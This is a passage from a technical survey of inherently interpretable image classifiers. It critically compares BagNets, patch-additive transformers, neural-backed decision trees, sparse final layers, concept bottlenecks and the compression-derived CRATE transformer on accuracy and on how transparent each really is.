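The patch scores for one class, arranged by position, form a heatmap of the image. In Brendel and Bethge's examples, most of the evidence lies on the object, often on its outline or on an animal's eyes and legs. BagNet can work almost as well by just counting the patches that favour a class. When Brendel and Bethge replaced each score with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, top-5 accuracy stayed within three or four points of the original, provided the threshold was well chosen.

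Sorting the patches of all validation images by score shows which features the network uses. Some of the patches with the most evidence for tench, a large fish, show fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. Printed text is evidence for "book jacket", so lettering on clothes and websites gets the same label. BagNet-33 mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple because slices of green cucumber in the picture had apple-like edges. Test accuracy would not reveal the tench shortcut, since the test photographs contain the same fingers.

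These discoveries still depend on a person guessing what the patches have in common. The tench patches contain skin, a green background and the boundary between the two, and the heatmap cannot show which of these raised the score. Brendel and Bethge use "interpretability" only for how the model combines evidence from patches into a decision. The patch scorer is a deep network that receives 33 × 33 × 3 = 3,267 numbers, and nobody has explained what its 2,048 features measure.

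BagNet is therefore transparent only from the patch scores onwards. At five seconds each, a person could add up the 576 scores for one class in 48 minutes, but working out even one of those scores would mean following a patch through a network with millions of weights. The reader can still be sure that whatever caused a patch's high score is somewhere in its 33 by 33 pixels.

### Do ordinary networks also add up patches?

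Brendel and Bethge argued that ordinary networks may work much like BagNets, and that deep learning improved on older methods mostly through better-tuned features rather than a different way of making decisions. They compared BagNets with several networks, including VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network. Across images, the correlation between VGG-16's class scores and BagNet's was 0.70 with 9-pixel patches, 0.79 with 17-pixel patches and 0.88 with 33-pixel patches. This is weak evidence because two accurate classifiers will agree on many images however they work, and Brendel and Bethge treat it only as a first hint.

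A scrambling test is more direct. A texture program adjusts the pixels of a new picture until its activations in a network have the same sums of products as those of the original:

G_ij = Σ_p F_i(p) F_j(p)

Here F_i(p) is the activation of channel i at position p. The sums record which features occur together but not where, so the new picture keeps the original's fur, eyes and leaves but jumbles them. People find many of these pictures hard to recognise, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 percent. These must be top-5 figures, since *Model Zoo* lists VGG-16 at 71.6 percent top-1 and 90.5 percent top-5.

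The test favours VGG-16 because the texture program preserves averages of the kind of activations that VGG networks compute. The test also doesn't work for newer architectures such as ResNet, and researchers don't fully understand why.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) challenges the idea that networks mainly recognise textures. Cutting pictures into a grid and shuffling the pieces left the average class with 24 percent of its normal accuracy, while smoothing away fine texture left 62 percent. Shuffling did more harm than smoothing in 88 percent of the classes, with exceptions including zebras, spider's webs and guacamole.

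That result is evidence against reliance on fine texture, but not necessarily against reliance on patches. A six-by-six grid divides a 224-pixel image into pieces about 37 pixels wide, and only about 2 percent of all possible 33-pixel patches fit inside a single piece. The rest cross a boundary between pieces, so shuffling might greatly reduce BagNet-33's accuracy too, even though it ignores the order of its patches.

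Brendel and Bethge avoided seams by hiding parts of the picture instead of moving them. If a network adds up patches, the effect of hiding several distant parts equals the sum of the effects of hiding each one alone:

s(x) − s(x with all parts hidden) = Σ_i [s(x) − s(x with part i hidden)]

In the four-patch example, replacing patch 1 with a blank patch whose features are all zero lowers the score by 12/4 = 3, and doing the same to patch 4 lowers it by 1.25. Blanking both lowers it by the sum of the two, 4.25. Brendel and Bethge point out that a linear bag of patches would give "bicycle" a higher score for five loose wheels than for a normal photograph of a bicycle.

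In one experiment, each picture was divided into squares, and every second square in every second row was replaced with its average colour, which hid about a quarter of the picture. The effect of hiding all these squares at once was then correlated with the sum of the effects of hiding each one separately. In VGG-16, parts more than 30 pixels apart barely interacted. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions. Correlation is a lenient measure, since it would be perfect even if hiding all the squares at once always did twice as much damage as the separate effects added together.

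In another experiment, they hid the 100 small squares, an eighth of the picture in all, that a heatmap marked as most important, and recorded how much probability the tested network still gave to its leading class. A lower number means that the heatmap found what the network relied on. The table compares BagNet-17's heatmaps with the best of four standard explanation methods that had full access to the tested network:

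| Network tested | Best standard method | BagNet-17 heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.162 | 0.151 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.379 | 0.263 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.479 | 0.371 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.423 | 0.326 |

BagNet's heatmaps identified the places in a picture that the other networks depend on better than methods designed to explain those networks. All of the networks, including BagNet, evidently depend on many of the same places. But the deeper networks kept more of their confidence when those places were removed, so they seem to use larger structures as well. The evidence that an ordinary network classifies images much as BagNet does, by adding up small patches, is good for VGG-16 but weaker for its more accurate successors.

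### Where small patches are enough

BagNets have been used mainly in eye medicine. Diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes, begins with tiny lesions scattered over the retina, and a 33-pixel patch can contain a whole lesion. Djoumessi and colleagues (2023) trained a BagNet on photographs of the retina and added an L1 penalty that pushes most patch scores to zero, so the heatmap shows only a few suspicious spots. On 15 photographs in which an ophthalmologist had marked the lesions, 79 percent of the patches that counted towards disease contained a marked lesion, compared with 22 percent without the penalty.

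The sparse BagNet was 92.8 percent accurate at deciding which patients needed referral, compared with 94.2 percent for ResNet-50. The gap looks small partly because 88 percent of the photographs needed no referral, so a classifier that never referred anyone would be 88 percent accurate. Among patients who did need referral, the sparse BagNet identified 75 percent and ResNet-50 identified 81 percent.

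The sparse model did much worse at grading severity. It recognised none of the severe cases and labelled 95 percent of them moderate. Djoumessi and colleagues suggest that the lesions in advanced disease are too large for the model. But a BagNet with the same patch size and no penalty recognised 52 percent of the severe cases, so the penalty must be at least part of the cause. Severe cases were also only 3 percent of the data, and a penalty on evidence may make a network less likely to learn rare classes.

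In a larger study, *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for the earliest signs of the disease. The sparse BagNet reached 90.6 percent accuracy and ResNet-50 reached 91.4 percent. On ten datasets from other sources, each network was more accurate on five, by up to ten points. About 94 percent of the patches that BagNet highlighted contained lesions, compared with 66 percent for a standard explanation method applied to ResNet-50.

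Six ophthalmologists then judged difficult photographs, chosen so that the model was right on 75 percent of them. Alone, the doctors were right 61 percent of the time. Seeing the model's prediction raised this to 76 percent. Adding boxes around the highest-scoring patches raised it to 79 percent, but this second increase is small enough to be chance. The boxes cut the average decision time from 15.9 to 11.7 seconds. Three of the six doctors had co-written the study. In *This actually looks like that* (2024) and *Clinically Interpretable Deep Learning via Sparse BagNets for Epiretinal Membrane*, patch-based models for another type of eye scan also performed about as well as ordinary networks.

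Small patches are less suitable when lesions are large. In *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification*, Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens (2025) graded age-related macular degeneration, which can affect larger areas of the retina. A plain BagNet scored 74.5 percent and ResNet-50 scored 78.2. Adding attention between nearby patches raised BagNet to 76.8 percent, or 77.3 with a sparsity penalty. However, attention lets each score depend on a region more than 100 pixels across, so the evidence for a bright spot on the heatmap may lie outside the small patch beneath it.

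### Transformers that add up patches

Vision transformers divide an image into patches, but attention mixes them at every layer. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) removes most of this mixing. In its Hindered Transformer (HiT), each patch passes through the layers alone. Each layer adds a weighted sum of the patch vectors to a separate class vector, which nothing else changes. The final class vector is therefore a sum over patches and layers, so the score from a linear classifier is a sum of one contribution per patch.

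The larger version of HiT reached 71.5 percent top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. Averaging two-by-two blocks of neighbouring patch vectors as they move through the layers raised this to 75.0 percent, compared with 83.6 for DeiT3-B, an ordinary transformer of similar design. An averaged vector can depend on several patches, and HiT's heatmap divides the credit equally among them. In a smaller HiT, replacing the averages with learned 3-by-3 filters raised accuracy from 65.6 to 75.9 percent after equally long training. Jeanneret and colleagues note that these filters make the model less interpretable because they mix information from neighbouring patches. The ten-point gain suggests how much accuracy a classifier loses when it cannot compare neighbouring patches.

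HiT's contributions are also less independent than BagNet's. A softmax over the whole picture sets the weights, so raising one patch's weight lowers the others. Suppose two patches have scores of 6 and 2 and a weight of 0.5 each, so they contribute 3 and 1. If someone changes a third patch so that it gets half the total weight, the first two contributions fall to 1.5 and 0.5, although neither patch has changed. The sum is still exact for a given picture, but a reader can't use it to predict how changing part of the picture would affect the result.

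*SAP-ViT* (Zhang, Nejdl and Tang, 2026) keeps ordinary attention and makes only the last step additive. Its class score is an exact sum over the final patch vectors, but by then each vector may contain information from anywhere in the picture, so the sum does not show how much each part of the picture contributed. A second network estimates which original patches contributed, and Zhang and colleagues describe the result as approximate. That network's training also pulls the estimate for each vector towards the vector's own original patch, even though the aim is to find information that came from elsewhere.

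### Learning patches without labels

Chen, Bardes and colleagues trained the patch scorer without labels in *Bag of Image Patch Embedding Behind the Success of Self-Supervised Learning* (2022). Their method, BagSSL, takes two patches from the same photograph and makes their feature lists more similar, while another term in the training objective stops all lists from becoming alike. Patches that tend to occur in the same photographs, such as fur and whiskers, should then have similar features. To classify a picture, BagSSL averages the features of its patches and applies a linear classifier, the only part that learns from labels.

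On CIFAR-10, the best version averaged 14-by-14-pixel patches and reached 91.5 percent accuracy, slightly above the 90.9 percent that the same method reached with whole images. A single random patch, covering less than a fifth of the picture, gave 83.6 percent. On CIFAR-100, averaging many patches gave 69.2 percent, about the same as using whole images.

ImageNet was harder for BagSSL, which reached 62 percent top-1 accuracy with 32-pixel patches, about five points below BagNet-33, which learns its features from labels. Another version averaged 16 patches, probably much larger ones, and scored 67.9 percent, compared with 73.2 percent for VICReg, a standard self-supervised method. Chen and colleagues did not tune their settings and think that better ones might close some of that gap. BagSSL's patch scorer is a ResNet, so it is no easier to understand than BagNet's. Thiry and colleagues used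 patch dictionaries instead of a deep scorer, but their method is much less accurate on ImageNet.

### Has the gap narrowed?

In 2019, BagNet-33 was about 9 points behind ResNet-50 in top-1 accuracy. Since then, black-box models have improved more than patch models. PyTorch's *How to train state of the art models using torchvision latest primitives* describes a newer training recipe that raises the same ResNet-50 to 80.9 percent without extra data. *Going Deeper With Image Transformers* (Touvron, 2021) reports 86.5 percent for a transformer trained only on ImageNet, which is almost 20 points above BagNet-33 and half a point above the 2026 transformer of Wang and colleagues.

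Some of this difference comes from training rather than from the restriction to patches. Nobody seems to have published a BagNet trained with the newer recipe, which added almost five points to ResNet-50's accuracy. A similar gain would put BagNet-33 in the low seventies, close to HiT without averaging. HiT was trained with a modern recipe, and even with averaging it is 8.6 points behind DeiT3-B and 11.5 behind Touvron's transformer. It comes closer to current models than BagNet does, partly because the rest of the picture influences how much each patch counts.

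## What does a decision tree on top of a neural network make transparent?

In a BagNet, a deep network scores each patch, and only the final sum is easy to check. A neural-backed decision tree also keeps the deep network but replaces its last layer with a series of choices, such as "animal or vehicle?" followed by "cat or dog?". *NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method and reported almost the same accuracy as ordinary networks, even on ImageNet.

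### From class weights to a tree

The last layer of most image networks is a linear classifier, which gives class k the score w_k · x, where x is the list of features from the backbone. Wan and colleagues build their tree from these weights:

1. Scale each class's weights to the same length, then repeatedly merge the most similar classes or groups until only one group is left.
2. Give each leaf the weights of its class, and each inner node the average weights of all the leaves below it.
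3. At each node, multiply the features by each child's weights and turn the resulting scores into probabilities with the softmax.

Suppose a network has three features and four classes, with weights (2, 1, 0) for "cat", (2, −1, 0) for "dog", (−2, 0, 1) for "car" and (−2, 0, −1) for "truck". The most similar pairs are cat with dog and car with truck. The average weights are (2, 0, 0) for the first pair and (−2, 0, 0) for the second. A picture with features (0.5, 1, 0) scores 1 for the first pair and −1 for the second, so the softmax gives the first pair 88 percent. Within that pair, "cat" scores 2 and "dog" scores 0, so "cat" also gets 88 percent. The probability of "cat" is the product along the path, 0.881 × 0.881, or 78 percent.

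The tree can make hard decisions, following the more probable branch at every node, or soft ones, picking the most probable leaf as Frosst and Hinton's trees do. The two can disagree, as they do for a picture with features (0.05, 0.1, 2):

| Class | Score in the original network | Probability of its pair | Probability within the pair | Probability of the leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
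| Dog | 0.0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Car | 1.9 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Truck | −2.1 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Hard decisions lead to "cat", while soft decisions lead to "car", the original network's answer. Soft decisions can therefore correct an uncertain choice near the root, but they make the explanation longer.

Wan and colleagues then train the network and tree together, minimising

−β log p_network(y) − ω log p_tree(y)

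where y is the correct class and the two probabilities come from the ordinary last layer and the soft tree. The weight ω starts at zero and grows during training, because the class weights mean little at first, while β shrinks.

### Accuracy beside the same network

The table compares each tree with an ordinary network that has the same backbone. The fourth column gives results for the ordinary last layer of a network trained with the tree loss.

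| Dataset | Backbone | Ordinary network | Ordinary last layer after tree training | Tree, hard | Tree, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.0% | – | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 97.6% | – | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 75.9% | 77.0% | 74.3% | 77.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 82.1% | 82.9% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet-18 | 64.1% | 66.6% | 61.6% | 63.8–64.2% |
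| TinyImageNet | WideResNet | 67.7% | 68.5% | 64.4% | 67.7% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 60.8% | – | – | 61.3% |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet | 77.2% | – | – | 76.6% |

The soft trees are within about one percentage point of their backbones' accuracy. By contrast, Zhou and Feng's forest of pixel trees reached only 50.2 percent on CIFAR-10, and *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data* (2024) reports 80.0 percent for a single tree on Fashion-MNIST. On ImageNet, the EfficientNet result is more informative than the ResNet-18 result, because the ResNet-18 used is nine points less accurate than the standard version.

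Some of the apparent gains in accuracy come from the extra training rather than the tree. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary last layers of the retrained networks were within 0.2 points of the soft trees. On TinyImageNet, the ordinary last layer of the retrained ResNet-18 beat the soft tree by more than two points and the hard tree by five. The hard tree is easier to read than the soft tree, but it is noticeably less accurate when there are many classes.

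Near-parity is what one should expect, because the backbone still computes the features. The tree doesn't even need to see those features. As Wan and colleagues note, multiplying them by averaged weights gives the average of the class scores:

½(w_cat + w_dog) · x = ½(s_cat + s_dog)

On CIFAR-10, the tree is another way of reading the network's ten class scores. In a standard ResNet-18, the layer that the tree replaces has 5,120 of the network's roughly 11 million weights. The layers before it are as opaque as in any other network.

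The backbone has to adapt to the tree. Without the tree loss, the soft tree on ResNet-18 reached only 61.9 percent on CIFAR-100 and 45.5 percent on TinyImageNet. A conventional decision tree on the network's features, with tests chosen to separate the classes well, did little better, at 64.5 and 52.1 percent.

### Does the "animal" node detect animals?

Wan and colleagues name the inner nodes using WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from specific to general. A node above "cat" and "dog" gets the name of their closest shared category, "mammal", so the name depends only on the class names below the node. An "animal" node in a CIFAR-10 tree computes the average score for bird, cat, deer, dog, frog and horse, and nothing guarantees that this average is high for other animals.

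To check a name, Wan and colleagues show the node pictures of classes that the network never saw in training, and count how often it picks the right side. In a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the animal-or-vehicle node sorted unseen CIFAR-100 animals and vehicles with 80 to 95 percent accuracy. ResNet-18 did worse on TinyImageNet pictures:

| Choice at the node | Unseen classes | Tree node | Ordinary network, judged by its final label |
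|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle | 71 | 74.8% | 66.1% |
| Placental or vertebrate | 36 | 54.9% | 45.5% |
| Carnivore or ungulate | 19 | 67.8% | 51.4% |
| Motor vehicle or craft | 9 | 77.8% | 69.3% |

The node names fit better than chance, and tree training helps, but a node that sends a quarter of unseen animals and vehicles the wrong way is a poor animal detector. The choice between "placental" and "vertebrate" is also flawed, since placental mammals are vertebrates.

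Individual classes give a better idea of what the nodes respond to. The CIFAR-10 tree put 88 percent of seashore pictures on the vehicle side, mostly under "ship", probably because of the water. It put 90 percent of teddy bears on the animal side, most often under "dog", which they resemble in colour and texture. In a less accurate network, the clustering grouped airplanes with cats and frogs. WordNet can name such a group too, but it has no terms for visual categories like "blue background", which Wan and colleagues found at some nodes of their CIFAR-100 tree.

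The questions in a tree can instead have a fixed meaning. *MYOPIA* (Mesabah, Elmansoury and Großmann, 2026) tested such trees with three vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, on four datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model was less accurate when it worked through the tree than when it was asked for the label directly. The models also answered questions about an object's attributes 10 to 14 points more accurately when given its name than when given its picture.

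### Do the explanations help people?

Wan and colleagues ran three surveys with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They compared the tree's path with a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that most affected an ordinary network's prediction.

The first survey tested whether people could spot mistakes. Each participant saw three pictures, one of them misclassified, with explanations but without the final label. People found the mistake in 237 of 600 responses with the tree and in 87 of 600 with saliency maps. Guessing would find about 200, so the tree helped only slightly, and its nearly threefold lead comes mainly from people doing worse than chance with the maps. The survey also hid the tree's last choice, where about 37 percent of its errors happen, which made those errors harder to spot.

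For the second survey, the researchers blurred the pictures so heavily that people labelled only 27 percent correctly without help. Participants then saw two conflicting predictions, one from the tree with its path and one from the ordinary network with its saliency map, and their accuracy rose to 42.5 percent. They followed the tree in 52 percent of responses and the network in 28 percent, although the researchers had chosen pictures on which each was right 30 percent of the time. Wan and colleagues call this an improvement in trust, but the tree's accuracy on these pictures gave participants no reason to trust it more than the network.

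In the third survey, the tree and the network always made the same prediction, and people chose which they trusted more, the tree's explanation or a saliency map. Of the 374 who chose one, 65.9 percent preferred the tree's explanation. The share was 73.5 percent for misclassified pictures, so people favored the tree's explanation most when the prediction was wrong.

### Trees fitted to an unchanged network

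Other researchers leave the network as it is and fit a tree to its features. *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* uses a VGG-16 network with 8,192 features and 16 ImageNet classes. The network was 93.2 percent accurate. A tree with 19 decision nodes reached 92.1 percent using a sixth of the features, and one with 15 nodes reached 90.4 percent using a twentieth.

The same paper tests whether the tree reveals something about the network itself. The researchers used the tree's weights to work out which features to switch off so that every picture would end at a chosen leaf. When they switched off the same features in the original network, it usually gave that leaf's label too. The tree therefore reveals features that the network depends on, but not what those features measure.

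In *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs*, Chyung, Tsang and Liu (2019) trained a linear classifier on ResNet-50's internal values for each of about 200 named concepts, such as "wheel" and "eyebrow", and kept the classifiers that were at least 75 percent accurate. A tree of depth 5 then used these concepts to classify pictures as flowers, dogs, cars or people. It labelled a picture a car if a wheel was detected, and a person if an eyebrow but no wheel was detected. The tree agreed with the network on 91.3 percent of pictures, but four such different classes are easy to tell apart.

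### Removing features from the last layer

A linear last layer is easier to read if each class uses only a few features. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) kept a trained ResNet-50 fixed and refitted its last layer with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. This cut the number of features per class from 2,048 to about 20, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.0 to 72.2 percent.

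The last few features matter far more. Keeping only the ten largest weights per class lowered accuracy to 69.8 percent, about a quarter of a point for each feature removed. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) reports 58.0 percent for the same kind of layer with five features per class, 18 points below its full network. Between 20 features and five, accuracy therefore fell by about a point for each feature removed.

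Retraining the backbone recovers most of this loss. QPM selects 50 features and assigns five to each class, favouring features that correlate with the class and differ from one another. A class's score is the plain sum of its five features. Training the backbone with this assignment fixed raises accuracy to 74.2 percent. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) also makes many similar classes share four of their five features, and reaches 75.3 percent.

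| Last stage on ResNet-50 | Features per class | Backbone retrained? | ImageNet top-1 | Loss against its full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse layer (Wong and colleagues) | about 20 | no | 72.2% | 1.8 points |
| Its ten largest weights (Wong and colleagues) | 10 | no | 69.8% | 4.3 points |
| Sparse layer (*QPM*) | 5 | no | 58.0% | 18.1 points |
| *QPM* | 5 | yes | 74.2% | 1.9 points |
| *CHiQPM* | 5 | yes | 75.3% | 0.8 points |

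These layers make some errors predictable. In one QPM, Rottweilers and Dobermans share four features and differ only in one that responds to the head. When a Doberman's head was outside the image, the model labelled it a Rottweiler. But with 50 features for 1,000 classes, each feature is used for 100 classes on average, and Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge that some features probably respond to several unrelated things. Retraining regains accuracy by changing what the features compute, which moves complexity out of the readable layer and into the unreadable network that computes the features.

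Wong and colleagues tested whether people could predict the output of a sparse layer. Participants saw computer-generated pictures of five features that the model used for an unnamed class, along with their weights, and chose which of three photographs the model would score highest for that class. They were right 63.0 percent of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6 percent with the full layer, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. The sparse layer still helped when the right answer was a photograph of another class. The study used a network trained to resist small changes to its input, because such networks have clearer features. With the sparse layer, this network was only 57.7 percent accurate on ImageNet.

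Another approach replaces the anonymous features with named concepts. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) extracted recurring patterns from ResNet-50's features. A language model named the patterns and marked which pictures contained them. The researchers trained one layer to predict these concepts and a sparse layer to predict the class from them. When five concepts accounted for at least 95 percent of a class's score on average, accuracy on ImageNet was 72.2 percent, four points below the original network's.

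De Santis and colleagues tested whether the concepts' names mattered by replacing them with random words on a dataset of 200 bird species. With three to five concepts per decision, the real names gave higher accuracy. With ten or more, random words did about as well, because the concept scores carried information about the species that was unrelated to the concepts' names. A reader could then see "red eye" in an explanation when the score behind it measured something else.

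## Are transformers derived from a compression objective transparent, and how accurate are they?

A decision tree or a sparse layer on top of a backbone leaves the backbone unexplained. Several researchers, many of them working with Yi Ma at UC Berkeley, have tried to derive the backbone from the goal of describing an image's features in as few bits as possible while keeping different kinds of feature apart. Each layer should then carry out one step towards that goal. Their best-known network, CRATE, closely resembles a vision transformer, and they call it fully mathematically interpretable.

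### Counting bits

Suppose a network describes each of an image's N patches by d numbers, and Z is a matrix with one column per patch. The coding rate estimates how many bits per patch it takes to store these numbers with an error of about ε:

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + d/(Nε²) · ZZᵀ)

I is the identity matrix, and the determinant, det, grows with the volume the columns fill. *ReduNet* (Chan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) explains the formula as packing that volume with small balls of radius ε and recording which ball each column falls into.

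Suppose there are four patches with two numbers each, and ε is 0.1. If two patches are (1, 0) and two are (0, 1), the determinant is 101 × 101 and the rate is 6.7 bits. If all four are (1, 0), the determinant is 201 and the rate is 3.8 bits. The rate is lower in the second case because all the patches lie along a single direction.

Rate reduction is the rate for everything together minus the average rate within groups. In the first example, each pair of identical patches needs 3.8 bits, so the reduction is 2.8 bits. In the second it is zero, because knowing a patch's group saves no bits. Chan and colleagues applied this to whole images, with classes as the groups. They proved that, with enough dimensions and a small enough ε, maximizing the reduction puts each class in its own subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent). The subspaces are perpendicular, and each class spreads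 widely within its own.

### ReduNet, a network built without backpropagation

ReduNet can learn without backpropagation, the usual method of working backwards from a network's errors to find how each weight should change. It calculates each layer's weights directly from the training features and their labels, so that the layer takes one gradient step that increases the features' rate reduction. It then uses the layer's output to calculate the next layer.

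A 30-layer ReduNet calculated from 500 MNIST digits assigned each test digit to the class with the nearest subspace and reached 89.8 percent accuracy. That is about two points below a linear classifier trained on 60,000 digits. Chan and colleagues then added a final layer and ran backpropagation on the full training set, which raised accuracy to 97.8 percent. The same design reached 93.2 percent when backpropagation started from random weights. The calculated weights are therefore a useful starting point, but after backpropagation they no longer follow from the formula.

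Rate reduction can also serve as the training objective for an ordinary network. A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 reached 94.0 percent accuracy, compared with 93.9 percent with the usual objective. When half of the training labels were wrong, it reached 84.3 percent, compared with 60.3 percent.

### How compression leads to attention

Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, derived CRATE from an objective with three terms:

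maximise R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z; U) − λ‖Z‖₀, where Rᶜ(Z; U) = Σ_k R(U_kᵀZ)

The first term spreads the patches out. The second compresses them within K subspaces, where U_k is a matrix of p learned directions and U_kᵀZ is the part of each patch that lies in subspace k. The third penalises each nonzero entry in Z. The groups are kinds of patch, not classes, so the objective needs no labels.

Each layer first takes a gradient step to lower Rᶜ. Write P_k for U_kᵀZ and γ for p/(Nε²). With natural logarithms, the exact gradient is

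∇Rᶜ = γ Σ_k U_k P_k (I + γP_kᵀP_k)⁻¹

The matrix P_kᵀP_k contains the match between every pair of patches. Yu and colleagues approximate the inverse by I − γP_kᵀP_k, then apply a softmax to the matches. If the subspaces together cover the whole space without overlapping, a step of size κ becomes

Z − κ∇Rᶜ ≈ (1 − κγ)Z + κγ² Σ_k U_k P_k softmax(P_kᵀP_k)

The sum is a form of attention. An ordinary transformer learns separate matrices for queries, keys and values, whereas here U_kᵀ supplies all three.

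The second step makes the patches sparse with a learned dictionary D, as in the scattering networks of Zarka and colleagues. It applies one round of ISTA, a standard sparse-coding algorithm:

Z_new = max(0, Z + ηDᵀ(Z − DZ) − ηλ)

As in those networks, weak matches with a pattern become zero. This step replaces the small two-layer network in each layer of an ordinary transformer.

CRATE stacks 12 or more such layers, each with its own subspaces and dictionary. The objective determines the form of the layers, but the weights come from ordinary backpropagation on image labels.

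### Accuracy on ImageNet

Each CRATE layer uses the same weights for queries, keys and values, so CRATE-Base is about as large as the small vision transformer (ViT). *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) later introduced CRATE-α, a larger version pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the full ImageNet collection. The table compares each model with a ViT of similar size and pretraining where the two papers give one.

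| Model | Weights | Pretraining | ImageNet top-1 | Comparable ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.1 million | none | 66.7% | 71.5% (5.7 million) |
| CRATE-Base | 22.8 million | none | 70.8% | 72.4% (22.1 million) |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 million | none | 71.3% | – |
| CRATE-α-Base, 16-pixel patches | 72 million | ImageNet-21K | 81.2% | – |
| CRATE-α-Base, 8-pixel patches | 72 million | ImageNet-21K | 83.2% | – |
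| CRATE-α-Large, 8-pixel patches | 254 million | ImageNet-21K | 85.1% | – |
| CRATE-α-Large, 16-pixel patches, 336-pixel images | 254 million | ImageNet-21K | 84.6% | 85.2% (about 300 million) |

Without pretraining, larger CRATE models were only a little more accurate than smaller ones. CRATE-Large was slightly less accurate than a ViT with a thirteenth as many weights. The ViT scores are also low by current standards. The 2026 transformer by Wang and colleagues, trained on the same images, reached 86.0 percent, 15 points above CRATE-Large, though its newer training recipe probably accounts for some of the difference.

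With pretraining, the gap to a similar ViT shrinks to 0.6 points. The 85.1 percent score is 6 points below that of CoCa, the best pretrained model. Reaching 85.1 percent also takes a lot of computation, because 8-pixel patches divide a 224-pixel image into 784 pieces instead of 196, and attention compares every pair of pieces.

Yang and colleagues got most of the improvement by changing the sparse-coding step. With 32-pixel patches and the same pretraining, the original CRATE scored 68.5 percent. Using four times as many dictionary patterns and two rounds of ISTA added 5.3 points. Using a second dictionary to turn the sparse code back into patch features added 2.0 points, and adding the result to the step's input instead of replacing the input with it gave another 0.7.

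They argue that these changes preserve mathematical interpretability, but the second dictionary weakens the derivation. The step uses the first dictionary, D, to find a few patterns that add up to approximately the input, then builds the output from different patterns in the second, D̂. With one round of ISTA instead of two, the step would add D̂ max(0, ηDᵀZ − ηλ) to its input, which has the same form as the two-layer network in an ordinary transformer. Some of the extra accuracy thus came from making CRATE more like the model it was meant to explain. Similarly, a second learned matrix made Zarka and colleagues' scattering network more accurate but stopped it from minimising its formula.

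### Does each layer compress?

Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, found a mismatch between the first step of the derivation and CRATE's layers. The derivation multiplies Z by (1 − κγ), which shrinks the patches, but the layers omit this factor and add the attention term to Z.

An example with one patch, described by the single number z = 1, shows the effect. With γ = 1, the coding rate is ½ log₂(1 + z²), or 0.50 bits. With κ = 0.1, the exact gradient step lowers z to 0.95 and the rate to 0.46 bits. In CRATE's version, the softmax of a single number is 1, so attention returns the patch itself. Adding a tenth of it raises z to 1.1 and the rate to 0.57 bits. With the shrinking factor restored, z and the rate would stay the same.

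Hu and colleagues explain the general case with the eigenvalues of I + γP_kᵀP_k, which measure how far the patches spread in each direction. The coding rate adds up their logarithms, and for an eigenvalue v close to 1,

log v ≈ (v − 1) − (v − 1)²/2

Lowering the rate requires lowering v. The first term, which supplies the missing factor, falls as v falls. The second term falls as v rises, so a step that follows only the second term increases the spread.

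In a test with 12 attention steps, random perpendicular subspaces and 196 random patches, every step raised the coding rate that it was supposed to lower.

They also noted that CRATE replaces the output matrix that the derivation requires, [U_1, …, U_K], with a freely learned one. To measure the effect, they trained four versions from scratch:

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Derived output matrix | 76.9% | 43.4% |
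| Derived output matrix, attention subtracted instead of added | 81.5% | 55.1% |
| Derived output matrix, transposed | 85.5% | 60.6% |
| Free output matrix (CRATE as published) | 86.7% | 62.4% |

Subtracting the attention term makes the step lower the coding rate, and it improved accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 12 points, which supports the objective. But transposing the matrix, which the derivation does not justify, gave higher accuracy still, and the free matrix gave the highest. The version that follows the published formulas is 19 points less accurate on CIFAR-100 than the version people use.

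The results for complete networks were more favourable. Hu and colleagues measured λ‖Z‖₀ + Rᶜ − R, which should fall from layer to layer. In untrained 12-layer networks, it fell almost steadily over the first nine layers and then rose. They suspect that the second step, which sets negative values to zero, does some of the compressing. During training, however, the measure rose at nearly every layer. They suggest that too much compression discards information needed to predict the labels.

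Networks with a lower value of the measure also tended to have a smaller gap between training and validation loss. Among networks of one width, the measure's rank correlation with this gap was 0.45, the highest of the 23 measures compared. Adding the measure to the training objective raised the accuracy of the published CRATE by only 0.12 points on each of the two datasets. It raised the accuracy of the version with the derived matrix by 0.7 points on one and 1.1 on the other.

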